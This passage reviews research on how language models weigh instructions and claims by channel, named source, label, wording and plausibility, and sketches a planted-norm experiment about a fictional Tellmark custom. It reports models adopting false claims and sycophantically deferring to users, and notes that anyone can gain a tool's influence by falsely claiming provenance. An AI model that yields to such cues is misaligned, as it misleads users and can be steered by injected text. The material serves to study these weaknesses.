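Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, compared social authority with the system and user roles. They gave models contradictory formatting instructions, such as to answer only in English and only in French. In the role test, they put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message with the task. In the social tests, they put both in one user message and credited them to different sources: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority.

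Their score is the number of answers that followed only the higher-ranked instruction, divided by the number that followed exactly one of the two:

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

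The figures support a narrower claim than Geng and colleagues' conclusion that social cues influence models more strongly than roles do. Each instruction had the higher rank half the time, so a model that ignored rank would score 50%. Qwen scored 14.4%, so position had a large effect, but in favour of the user message, perhaps because the instruction there came last and next to the task. Position moved Qwen's score 36 points away from 50%, while the CEO label moved it 4 points.

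GPT-4o mini was the only model that responded more strongly to every social cue than to position. Taken at face value, Claude's scores mean it followed the intern and the blog more often than the CEO and *Nature*. Consensus was the only cue that shifted all three models in the expected direction.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, ran the social tests on two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2.5 7B. With short prompts, the models followed the higher-ranked speaker in 34% to 55% of answers and the system message in 7% to 14%. The system figures are identical to those Geng and colleagues published, so only the social results are new. The social percentages are shares of all answers, including those that followed neither instruction. Without the share that followed the lower-ranked speaker, it is unclear whether the labels had any effect.

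All these models are old. Newer models followed the system prompt in most of the conflicts that McCauley and colleagues tested, so the roles probably matter much more now. Neither study crossed the two cues, for example by attributing the system prompt's instruction to an intern and the user's to a CEO.

### A "verified" source and a confident user

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the eight, the note changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 were at the low end and Grok 4.20 at the high end. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.6%, though the researchers could score only about 77% of its replies.

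They also had the user endorse the same wrong answer while claiming to be a domain expert. The table shows the rise in wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the models:

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

In the other three models, the two effects were much closer in size. The wording exaggerates the contrast between speakers, because the source is "verified" while the user is only "pretty sure". In the five open-weight models, a hedged note from a source also changed fewer answers than a verified one, so stated confidence affects the answers even when the kind of speaker stays the same.

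#### Changing deference to one speaker and not the other

Kumar and Chopra next tested whether deference to sources and agreement with users depend on the same processes inside a model. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts with the wrong source note, and subtracted the average for prompts without it. The result is a "source direction", and prompts with the user's claim gave a "user direction" in the same way. They then removed one direction at a time while the model read new prompts:

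h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The table shows the change in wrong answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | With the source note | With the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
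| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction or the user direction mainly affected the model's response to that kind of cue. The effects were less distinct in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra drew no causal conclusion about a fourth model, OLMo 2, because removing a direction for the assistant's general persona reduced deference to the source just as much.

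Shapira and colleagues found more overlap. In two small models, they zeroed 1,000 weights selected using only examples of the model giving in to a user. The models then also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results. When the researchers selected weights using examples with credible sources instead, about a third were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave 70% to 85% overlap.

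These findings are compatible if the two kinds of deference share part of their mechanism. Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. They suggest, as an interpretation, that the shared part encodes the presence of any endorsement and the small remainder encodes who made it.

Removing the source direction also reduced wrong answers by about 20 to 31 points when the endorsement was in a system message or a block marked as a retrieved document, so models may process a named source in a similar way wherever it appears. This result doesn't show whether the endorsement was more influential in one position than the other.

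*Who is In Charge?*, a follow-up to *Control Illusion*, was less successful in trying to turn social authority into role authority. It used the difference in activations between the consensus and system-user tests to try to strengthen the system role. This made models comply more with whichever instruction they apparently already favoured, but random directions did the same. In Kumar and Chopra's work, random directions changed the results by only 1 or 2 points, so their findings don't have this problem.

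### Labels that name no one

Developers often put a short label such as "Reference:" in front of a passage. It identifies neither the channel nor a speaker, but it can have a very large effect. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, took 500 exam questions and added the same wrong assertion to each under different labels. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer that the assertion named:

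| Model | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5's adoption rate was 80.2% with the label "Reference:". The obvious explanation is that an example illustrates something without making a claim about the current question. Zhu and colleagues' test of nested labels supports this. When they put the "Reference:" sentence inside an "Example:" frame, GPT-5.5's adoption fell from 82.6% to 28.2%, so the word "Reference" wasn't enough on its own to keep adoption high.

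But the meaning of the label can't explain everything. The nonsense label "Zorple:" produced 88.4% in Llama 3 8B, more than "Instruction:" did.

In the simplest Tellmark layout, only the retrieved condition has a label, "Retrieved passage:", which resembles "Reference:". If verdicts shift more in that condition, the label alone might be the cause. To control for this, the experimenter can put the label in every channel, or give the plain user message a nonsense label of similar length. "Example custom:" would be a poor choice of label because it might suppress the norm's effect in every channel.

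### Keeping the messages equally plausible

The Tellmark table uses the same norm in every cell, so the norm's plausibility can't favour one source. But plausibility can skew the comparison when two sources contradict each other in a single prompt. If the ethics board supports telling and the commenter supports keeping quiet, the model's verdict may match the board's only because telling was more plausible to begin with.

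Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing both the facts and the sources. They produced two versions of each fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They changed numbers only slightly, checked the alternatives by hand, and presented both versions as tables to remove differences in style. The sources were invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals, so the models had general assumptions about each kind of source but no knowledge of a particular one.

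Their measure of source preference is

source preference = P(A with both sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

where A is one of the two answers and P is its probability. A positive value means that A's source helped A more than the other source helped its rival. Suppose Ana's prompt contains both norms, and the probability of "wrong" is 50% without sources. If it rises to 62% when the board supports telling and the commenter supports keeping quiet, the preference for the board is 12 points. If swapping the two sources lowers it to 40%, the preference for the board is 10 points the other way. The average, 11 points, is a better estimate than either alone, because a lean towards one of the norms mostly cancels.

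Overall, 13 open-weight models preferred the government as a source, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when a second social media user repeated the claim in a separate table, every model preferred social media to the government. Repeating the first user's table had almost as large an effect (30 points on average, compared with 34), although it added no new source. When one table named both users, the models still preferred the government.

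A planted-norm test could easily repeat a norm by accident. If the user quotes the board and a tool then returns the board's page, the norm appears twice in the model's context. A larger shift in the model's verdicts could then come from the repetition rather than the second channel. The control is a prompt in which the user quotes the board twice.

Asking models which source they find more credible doesn't replace measuring how sources affect their choices. Schuster and colleagues asked models this question for 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 38 of them, the model's stated preference was significantly opposite to the one it had shown when choosing between facts.

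### From facts to norms

In the factual experiments, a source matters because it may know the answer. The same is true for some norms. A survey institute is more likely than a forum commenter to know what most people in Tellmark approve of, so the findings above probably apply best to norms that report what people do or approve of.

A model can copy "The answer is B" straight into its reply, but what most people in Tellmark approve of doesn't settle whether Ana acted wrongly, so the model needs an extra step to reach a verdict. Zhu and colleagues found that adoption fell almost to zero on arithmetic problems, where the model had to work out the answer itself. If a model reasons its way to a verdict on Ana, a named source might have much less influence than it does on exam questions.

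Unlike a textbook, which can't change which answer is correct, an authority can also create a norm. If the Tellmark board has the power to set rules for workers, its announcement gives Ana a new duty. If the verdict then shifts more for the board than for the commenter, the model might be treating the board as better informed or as having made a rule. The experimenter can separate these explanations by stating in one version that the board only studies customs and in another that its decisions bind workers.

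Moral claims are even further removed. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual deference shares a mechanism with social sycophancy, which includes excessive validation of a user's moral views. Opus 5's 21% is therefore weak evidence of how often it would accept a user's opinion of Ana. Named sources can also push moral choices in the opposite direction, as some survey cues did in the triage experiments.

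The closest value-laden evidence comes from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), which compared spiritual and scientific testimony in six models. In the first study, models rated obscure New-Age statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the statements more credible from the physicist. Guan tested each model both as itself and in the role of those participants. Models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of these twelve combinations and showed no clear preference in the other two. When Guan replaced the New-Age terms with physics vocabulary, leaving the statements just as empty, models favoured the physicist in ten of the twelve.

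A named source's influence thus depended on whether the source suited the claim. A single ranking, such as the one that put government first for dates and headquarters, may not hold for norms. For example, a statistics office might be more persuasive about what workers do, and an ethics board about what they ought to do.

Another of Guan's studies tested how much a person's forecasting record affects models' ratings of that person's other claims. Two villagers, Oren and Teo, had forecast the river level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10, which is no better than guessing. Each then endorsed explanations of local events, such as that goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground had caused a fever. Models rated how likely each explanation was to be true, from 0 to 100.

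In five of the six models, the better forecaster's endorsement had an effect 18 to 30 points larger than the other's for natural causes, but at most 6 points larger for spiritual ones. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly used the forecasters' track records for anything except new forecasts.

The models initially gave spirits almost no credence, so an endorsement from either man may have had little effect on the ratings. Guan therefore had the models answer as lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings considerably. The difference between natural and spiritual claims remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5. In this version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to count the forecaster's record in favor of his spiritual claims, but only when he said that a river spirit had guided him. His advantage on those claims was 14.4 points when he credited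 the spirit and 3.0 when he credited a measuring post.

Guan's study only partly addresses norms, because whether a spirit caused a fever is still a question of fact. But an experimenter could adapt the design. Oren would have correctly answered 18 of 20 questions about Tellmark's customs, and Teo 10 of 20. Each would then endorse an approval report ("most people think a worker should tell the employer") and a moral claim ("a worker ought to tell the employer").

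If Oren's record increased the influence of the approval report but not of the moral claim, the model would apparently be separating knowledge of customs from moral authority. If it increased both equally, the model might be treating Oren as an authority on morals too, or it might be treating his moral claim as another report of what people in Tellmark think. Asking the model in separate runs whose view the moral claim expresses would help distinguish these two explanations. Running the whole design once with the records and endorsements in the user message and once with them in a tool result would show whether the channel changes the effect of a record.

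## How plausible and how persuasive the planted norm is

Some norms would change the model's verdict on Ana regardless of who stated them, because the model already rates their conclusion as likely or because they come with a good argument. Plausibility is how likely the model rates the norm, or the verdict it supports, before any source endorses it. Persuasiveness is how much the norm's wording and reasons change verdicts when its source and conclusion stay the same. Both are properties of content, but if either differs between channels, its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the channel.

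Plausible norms often come with good reasons, so it helps to look at cases where the two come apart:

| Case | Norm |
|---|---|
| Plausible and stated flatly | In Tellmark, a worker who learns that a colleague is looking for another job is expected to keep it private. |
| Implausible but well argued | In Tellmark, a worker who learns that a colleague is looking for another job is expected to announce it at the next staff meeting. The law there makes employers match any rival offer that staff announce, so the colleague usually gets a pay rise. |
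| So odd that it looks like a test | In Tellmark, a worker who learns that a colleague is looking for another job is expected to sing the news to the employer through a keyhole. |

The norm of keeping it private may barely change the verdict, because the model already answers "not wrong" in 70% of runs and the sentence gives it no reason to give that answer more often. A small shift here doesn't mean that the model ignored the norm.

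Few people would guess that any country has the staff-meeting custom. But a model that accepts the explanation has a strong reason to call Ana's silence wrong, because Ben probably missed out on a pay rise as a result. The model's verdict could shift a lot even though the norm was implausible at first.

The keyhole norm might make the model think the text is a joke or a test. The model could then ignore the norm, play along or become warier of everything else in the prompt. The verdict shift would measure that reaction. The reaction may also depend on the channel, because a user who types the sentence could be playing a game and a database that returns it could be faulty. An experimenter can identify such norms by asking the model, in separate runs, what it thinks the text is for.

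### The evidence-integration formula

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, proposed a formula for how a model combines its own view with information from outside. Their main experiments used arithmetic. In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15 and a calculator reports 137, although the answer is 127. Before showing a model the wrong number, the researchers measured how likely it was to give each answer unaided. The formula is

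final log-odds = weight × prior log-odds + push

| Term | In the arithmetic example | Possible counterpart for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Prior log-odds | How strongly the model favours 137 over 127 before it sees the report | The log-odds of "wrong" without a norm |
| Weight | How much of that initial preference still counts afterwards | How much the baseline verdict still counts once the norm is there |
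| Push | What the report adds in favour of 137 | What the norm adds in favour of "wrong" |
| Final log-odds | How strongly the model favours 137 after it sees the report | The log-odds of "wrong" with the norm |

In Kawada and Kellis, the push is a sum that includes the model's own check of the answer, multiplied by how much influence that check has, and cues about the source, such as its channel, claimed origin and wording. The sum also includes the model's ability on the problem and minor features such as formatting. Plausibility therefore enters through the prior log-odds, while the channel, the named source and persuasive wording are all part of the push, so one can't tell from a single measured push which of them produced it.

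Suppose that the weight is 0.4 and the push is 3. A verdict with prior log-odds of −2 ends at 0.4 × (−2) + 3 = 2.2, and one with prior log-odds of −5 ends at 0.4 × (−5) + 3 = 1.0. The table compares this with a weight of 1, which is what a model would have if it followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

| | Prior −2 (12%) | Prior −5 (0.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.4, push 3 | 2.2 (90%) | 1.0 (73%) |
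| Weight 1, push 3 | 1.0 (73%) | −2.0 (12%) |

For a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule gives a push of 3 to a source that is right about 95% of the time. The less plausible verdict then ends 61 points behind the other if the model's initial doubt has a weight of 1, but only 17 points behind if the weight is 0.4.

A low weight can also make comparisons between shifts misleading. In the top row, the log-odds rise by 4.2 for the more plausible verdict and by 6.0 for the less plausible one. A researcher who compared these shifts would conclude that the norm for the less plausible verdict was more persuasive, although both norms gave the same push. With a weight of 1, both shifts would be 3.

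### What the weights were

On arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models, so every model discounted its own initial view. It was lower when the wrong number came from a tool than when a user reported it:

| Model | User message | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
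| Qwen3 32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Across the nine models, the weight on a model's initial preference between the two answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 for user messages and from 0.00 to 0.44 for tool results. Gemma 4 E4B had the weight of 0.00, meaning its initial preference made no difference after a tool result.

If the weight on the model's prior log-odds differs between channels, the channel effect will depend on how plausible the norm is. For example, suppose the weight is 0.6 for the user message and 0.2 for the tool result, and the norm adds a push of 3 in both. With prior log-odds of −2, the verdict's probability is 86% after the user message and 93% after the tool result, a difference of 7 points. With prior log-odds of −5, the probabilities are 50% and 88%, a difference of 38 points. With prior log-odds of +2, the probability is slightly higher after the user message, at 99% compared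 with 97%, because the model discounts its own support for the verdict more after a tool result.

Kawada and Kellis compared pairs of wrong answers to the same problem, one of which the model found much more likely than the other beforehand. In six of eight models, the tool's advantage over the user in getting an answer accepted was 3.5 to 17.1 points smaller for the likelier answer. This is partly a ceiling effect, because models often accepted nearly every tool result, so only the acceptance rate for the user's answers had room to rise.

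Besides changing the role, the tool condition also added a sentence about the tool to the system prompt and a tool call to the conversation. As with the experiments in the earlier sections, the lower weight reflects the combined effect of all these differences.

#### Claiming a source

A user could gain some of a tool's influence by saying that a number came from one. All nine models adopted a wrong number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. Changing the tool's name in the tool channel made little difference.

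Kawada and Kellis distinguish claimed provenance, the origin stated in the text, from authenticated provenance, which is established outside it. The model in these experiments could read only the claim, so anyone who can write to the relevant part of the prompt can gain the same advantage by making the same claim. In a planted norm, "I looked this up" is a source cue even if the experimenter added it only to make the sentence sound natural, so it should appear in every channel or in none.

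### Would the formula work for moral verdicts?

All of these tasks were factual, so applying the formula to moral verdicts is a hypothesis. The models had to reply with a number, which they could copy, whereas a norm about Tellmark doesn't state the verdict on Ana. The weight for Llama 3.3 70B also varied by subject, at 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic puzzles, so there is no reason to expect 0.4 on moral questions.

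An experimenter can test the hypothesis with a set of Tellmark stories whose baselines range from mostly "wrong" to mostly "not wrong". The final log-odds, plotted against the baseline log-odds, should form a straight line whose slope is the weight and whose height at a baseline of zero is the push. One story isn't enough, because some combination of weight and push will fit any single result. Each story also needs many baseline runs, because random error in the baseline flattens the line and makes the weight look lower than it is.

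In the invented counts for Ana, the baseline log-odds were −0.85. They rose to 0.20 with the norm of telling and fell to −1.39 with the norm of keeping it private. If the two norms are equally persuasive, each shifts the log-odds by half the gap between those two values, or 0.79. The midpoint is −0.59, which is 0.7 times the baseline, so the weight on the baseline is 0.7. On this account, the norm of telling had the larger effect (1.05 against 0.54) because the model also discounted its initial lean towards "not wrong", which added to that norm's effect and reduced the other's.

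A weight of 1 with unequal pushes of 1.05 and 0.54 fits the same counts just as well. Testing stories with the opposite baseline, where the model initially leans towards "wrong", would distinguish these explanations. The advantage should switch to the norm of keeping it private if the cause is a low weight, but stay with the norm of telling if that norm really is more persuasive.

Blandfort and colleagues provide some evidence of unequal pushes in moral choices. They found asymmetry in many triage conditions with a baseline near 50%. At 50% the prior log-odds are zero, so discounting them by the weight changes nothing, and the weight can't easily explain the asymmetry.

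### Measuring plausibility beforehand

The baseline verdict measures how plausible the model finds the conclusion about Ana, not how believable it finds the custom. A model might believe that workers in some country report one another's plans and still think that Ana did nothing wrong.

The simplest way to measure the custom's plausibility is to ask the model how likely a country is to have it, on a scale from 0 to 100, without saying where the sentence came from. A comparison is probably better for a flipped pair. The experimenter describes both customs as possibilities, asks which one a country is more likely to have, and swaps their order in half the runs. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can also give the beginning of the sentence, "In Tellmark, a worker who learns that a colleague is looking for another job is expected to", and compare the probabilities of the two endings.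 This method is the closest to what Kawada and Kellis did. They compared only answers with the same number of tokens, because longer text usually has a lower probability.

The ratings should not come from the channels under test. Suppose the model rates the custom's likelihood at 45 when a user reports it and 60 when a tool returns it. The tool may have made the custom more believable, and that may be why it changes more verdicts. Adjusting for the 15-point difference would then remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

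Every rating question has to go in some message, usually the user's. This does little harm if the question doesn't assert the norm and the experimenter uses the same ratings for every channel. Any bias in the ratings is then the same for the system prompt as for the tool result, so it can't create a difference between them.

#### Ratings may not predict influence

A model can reject a claim when asked about it and still rely on it. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles along with proposed solutions that broke the rules. When the researchers asked the models to check the solutions and let them write out their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of them. When the task was to solve the puzzle, all twelve adopted at least 93% of the solutions they had rejected.

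The models could show their working when they checked a solution but not when they used one, which probably explains part of the gap. On some of the science problems, Gemma 4 31B adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply at once. When it could work through the problem first, it adopted 45% in the third of cases with the least working and 21% in the third with the most. So a plausibility rating a model reaches after long reasoning may poorly predict the verdicts it gives immediately. The experimenter should use the same reasoning setting for both and check whether the ratings predict verdict shifts before relying on them.

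### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how wording affects whether a model accepts a claim. They took 3,462 facts, such as the capital of France, and replaced each answer with a wrong one. They wrote each false claim in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 statements. Some changed the grammatical form, and others changed the evidence cited, the speaker's certainty or the tone.

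After each statement, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. It counted as following the statement only if it answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Du and colleagues excluded facts that a model got wrong without the statement. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analysed the 16 that got enough of the facts right without it.

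Six kinds of wording ranked significantly higher than chance, averaged over the models:

- Child-directed language ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")
- Imperatives ("Remember that London is the capital of France")
- Formal language
- Appeals to an authority, such as a reference book
- Suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France")
- Emotional appeals

Counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, expressions of uncertainty and questions ranked significantly lower. The test compared ranks, so it doesn't show how many points an experimenter would gain by changing the wording.

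Some of these results reflect what the sentence claims rather than how persuasive it is. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true while Paris is the capital, so a model that answers "Paris" hasn't rejected the sentence. A model can also answer within a supposed situation without believing the supposition.

This matters for the approval report, the wording that says what most people in Tellmark think. It has the same form as a report of someone's belief, which is weak evidence about France in the factual test. But the approval report is meant to tell the model what people believe, so it might be more influential than the ranking suggests. A model that treats it like the brother's opinion, however, will accept that people in Tellmark think this and leave its verdict on Ana unchanged.

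Larger Gemma and Llama models generally followed the false statements less often. But the differences between wordings tended to grow with size in the Gemma models, so a more resistant model isn't necessarily less sensitive to wording. Du and colleagues used only false claims that contradicted the models' knowledge and varied one feature at a time, so their results can't show whether an imperative increases compliance with a plausible norm as much as with an implausible one, or what happens when an authority also expresses uncertainty.

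### Reasons that change the case

Arguments for a norm often contain new facts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied the effect of changing the description of a moral dilemma itself. In one of their examples, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model chooses whether to kill him.

Contextual MoralChoice contains 302 original dilemmas and up to three altered versions of each. The 269 alterations about consequences spell out the benefits of breaking the moral rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. The 138 about emotion describe the victims' suffering vividly, and the 178 about relationships replace strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as the model's "family" in the role it was playing. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with different question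 formats and both orders of the options.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequences had the largest average effect across the models, followed by emotion and then relationships. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found the reverse order, with relationships adding 12.2 points, emotion 10.5 and consequences 8.3. An experimenter's intuition about which argument is strongest may therefore be a poor guide to what will sway a model, so it is better to test the arguments on the model first.

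These additions change the facts of the case instead of planting a norm. Replacing hostages with family members changes who is in danger, and some people think this changes what the decision-maker ought to do. A norm that includes a reason could also change the facts. If the sentence says that firms in Tellmark often close when someone leaves without warning, Ana's silence becomes riskier for everyone who works there. The model might then change its verdict because of that risk and not because of the custom.

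Sauter and Schirmer tested only additions that favoured breaking the rule. They had no additions that favoured keeping it and no irrelevant ones as a control, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the reasons and how much from adding text. In other experiments, Shaw and colleagues found that neutral stories changed models' moral choices. The changes here were in a consistent direction, so random disturbance is unlikely to explain all of them, but some of the 5 to 15 points may have nothing to do with the reasons.

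Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average rate of rule-breaking with the additions against its rate without them, and the slopes were close to 1. Models that usually kept to the rules shifted about as much as models that didn't. This is compatible with the low weights on arithmetic, because the slope compares averages across 22 models, in probabilities, while the weight compares answers within one model, in log-odds.

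### Arguments against a verdict the model has given

Another way to test persuasion is to let a model give its verdict and then argue with it. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They selected 40 pieces of moral reasoning and challenged each with three kinds of message:

| Message | What it contained | How it ended | Changed judgments |
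|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A consensus of ethicists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, and the view of a well-known philosopher | Asked how the model would revise its judgment | 97.5% |
| Emotion | The pain of those affected and a rhetorical question | Asked the model to reconsider with empathy | 77.5% |
| Consequences | Unnamed studies of similar cases, with a percentage | Asked whether the model would reconsider | 60.0% |

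The results don't establish that authority persuades models more than argument does, because the messages also differed in wording, length, sources and reasons. The question in the authority message was how the model would revise its judgment, which implies that it will, while the question in the consequences message was only whether it would. With 40 trials of each kind, the difference between the emotion and consequences messages could easily be due to chance.

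The percentages are also an upper bound on reversed verdicts. Huang and colleagues relied on the models' self-reports of whether their judgment had changed, and they counted modified positions as well as reversals. They used no control message that asked for an update without giving an argument, so we don't know how many judgments would have changed without one.

Most of the messages recommended something vague, such as a more flexible ethical stance or more compassion, and none was written for a particular dilemma, so it is often unclear which verdict they favoured. In a planted-norm test, researchers need to know which verdict the norm favours, or they can't distinguish persuasion from backfire.

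Huang and colleagues also compared reasoning that relied mainly on one ethical theory with reasoning that moved between theories, such as from duties to consequences. Persuasion succeeded in 68.3% of trials with single-theory reasoning and 88.3% with mixed reasoning. Most of this gap came from the message about consequences, for which the rates were 40% and 80%. A model may be easier to persuade on some stories than on others even if its baseline verdicts are the same, which is another reason to use identical stories in every channel.

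### Changing one feature at a time

Length, hedging, reasons and emotive wording often change together, as they did in those messages. An experimenter can start from the approval report and vary them separately:

| Feature | Version of the norm |
|---|---|
| Plain | In Tellmark, most people think that a worker who learns that a colleague is looking for another job should tell the employer. |
| Longer | The plain version, followed by: "Roads there often flood when rain falls without warning." |
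| Hedged | It may be that, in Tellmark, most people think that a worker who learns that a colleague is looking for another job should tell the employer. |
| With a reason | The plain version, followed by: "Firms there often close when someone leaves without warning." |
| Emotive | In Tellmark, most people think that a worker who learns that a colleague is looking for another job should tell the poor, trusting employer. |

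The sentences about floods and firms have the same number of words, so comparing these two versions shows what the reason adds beyond length. None of the three wording and persuasion experiments controls for length in this way. The evidence on hedging is better. Uncertain statements ranked low in the study by Du and colleagues. In eight of the nine models tested on arithmetic, a user who cited a calculator but doubted having typed the problem correctly had an influence between those of a confident report and a bare opinion.

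Emotive wording is the hardest to isolate because it tends to imply facts. Calling the employer "trusting" suggests that the firm relies on its staff to speak up, which bears on whether Ana misled anyone. The flipped norm needs an equally emotive phrase, such as "keep the poor, trusting colleague's secret", but even this isn't an exact match.

To find out whether a reason strengthens the norm or just changes the case, the experimenter can add the fact about firms closing to Ana's story, with and without the plain norm. Suppose the model answers "wrong" 30% of the time with neither, 40% with the norm alone, 45% with the fact alone and 52% with both. The norm then adds 10 points without the fact and 7 with it. A researcher who tested only the norm and its reason together would attribute all 22 points to the norm. It is not surprising that the combined effect is smaller than 25 points, the sum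 of the separate effects. Kawada and Kellis found the same pattern on arithmetic, where two messages proposing the same answer had less effect together than their separate effects would suggest.

### How content can imitate or hide a channel effect

"Staff are expected to tell the employer when a colleague is looking for another job" sounds natural as company policy, so the model can easily read it as the deployer's rule when it appears in a system prompt. It is odd as the only result of a search for workplace customs in Tellmark, because it names neither the country nor the firm whose staff it means. If it shifted verdicts by 20 points in the system prompt and 9 in the tool result, the 11-point channel effect might come from the deployer's authority, but it might also come from the sentence making less sense as a search result.

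Rewriting the norm to suit each channel can make it more persuasive in some channels than in others. A realistic search result might say that "some workers report" a custom, while a realistic system prompt would state it as a rule. If tool results influence the model more than system prompts do, the hedged wording could offset that difference, and the experimenter would find no channel effect.

A very plausible norm can hide a channel effect because a verdict that starts close to 100% has little room to rise. A very implausible norm can exaggerate the effect if the model discounts its initial view more in one channel than in another. Testing norms at several levels of plausibility shows whether a channel effect holds generally or depends on the starting verdict.

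Before the main test, the experimenter can ask a model how unusual each candidate sentence would be in a deployer's instructions, a user's message, a reference document and a search result. Because this question is about style, the channel is less likely to affect the answers than if the question were about truth. Sentences that would be unusual in only one of the four places are best avoided.

Some norms will still suit one channel better than the others. For these, the experimenter can write one version as a policy and another as a report about Tellmark, and put both in all four channels. If the policy shifts verdicts more in the system prompt and the report shifts them more in the tool result, the model is responding to how well the wording fits the channel, and neither channel is stronger regardless of wording.

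## How to separate source effects from content effects

To find out whether channels differ in the same way for different norms, an experimenter needs a crossed design, in which every norm appears in every channel. Testing one norm in four channels shows only how much the channel matters for that norm, and testing forty norms in one channel shows only how much the content matters in that channel.

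### Building the crossed design

Suppose the experimenter writes forty direction-flipped pairs of customs, each on a different topic, and three short stories for each topic. The Tellmark pair goes with Ana's story and two others about workers who know of a colleague's plans. Each pair appears only with the three stories on its own topic, and with all three in every channel. Pairing every norm with every story would be ideal, but a custom about job searches has no bearing on a quarrel over a parking space.

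Next, the experimenter needs a frame that stays the same in every prompt. The one below has five slots, each for one sentence about Tellmark:

| Slot | Where the sentence goes |
|---|---|
| System prompt | At the end of the deployer's instructions |
| Early user message | After the user's request for a search on working life in Tellmark |
| Tool result | In the text that the search returns |
| Retrieved passage | In the last user message, under the label "Retrieved passage" |
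| Late user message | In the same message, just before the question |

One slot holds the norm or its flipped twin, and the other four hold placebo sentences of about the same length, such as the one about the broken lift. The experimenter draws the placebos at random from a pool. In the baseline prompt, all five slots hold placebos. This design extends Bronder's swap from two texts to five. Every prompt has the same messages, the same tool call and nearly the same length, so all the channels can share one baseline.

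Each story needs eleven prompts: the norm and its twin in each of the five slots, plus the baseline. With 120 stories, that makes 1,320 prompts, and ten runs of each make 13,200. The table shows what each control is for:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Flipped twin | Any mention of the topic makes the model stricter or more lenient |
| Placebos | Any extra sentence about Tellmark changes the verdict |
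| Same stories in every channel | One channel happened to get the cases on which the model wavers |
| Question always at the end of the last user message | Moving the question changes the verdict |
| Tool call in every prompt | Calling a tool changes the verdict |
| Similar length and plain prose in every slot | Longer or differently formatted text has more influence |
| "Wrong" as option A in half of the runs | The model prefers one letter |
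| Random order of runs | The model changed during the experiment |

The user channel has an early slot and a late slot because the system prompt has to come first and the question last, so no arrangement puts every channel at the same distance from the question. The early slot comes soon after the system prompt, and the tool result comes between the two user slots. If a norm has about the same effect in both user slots, position probably matters little. If it has more effect in the late slot, the average of the two is a fairer comparison for the tool result than either alone.

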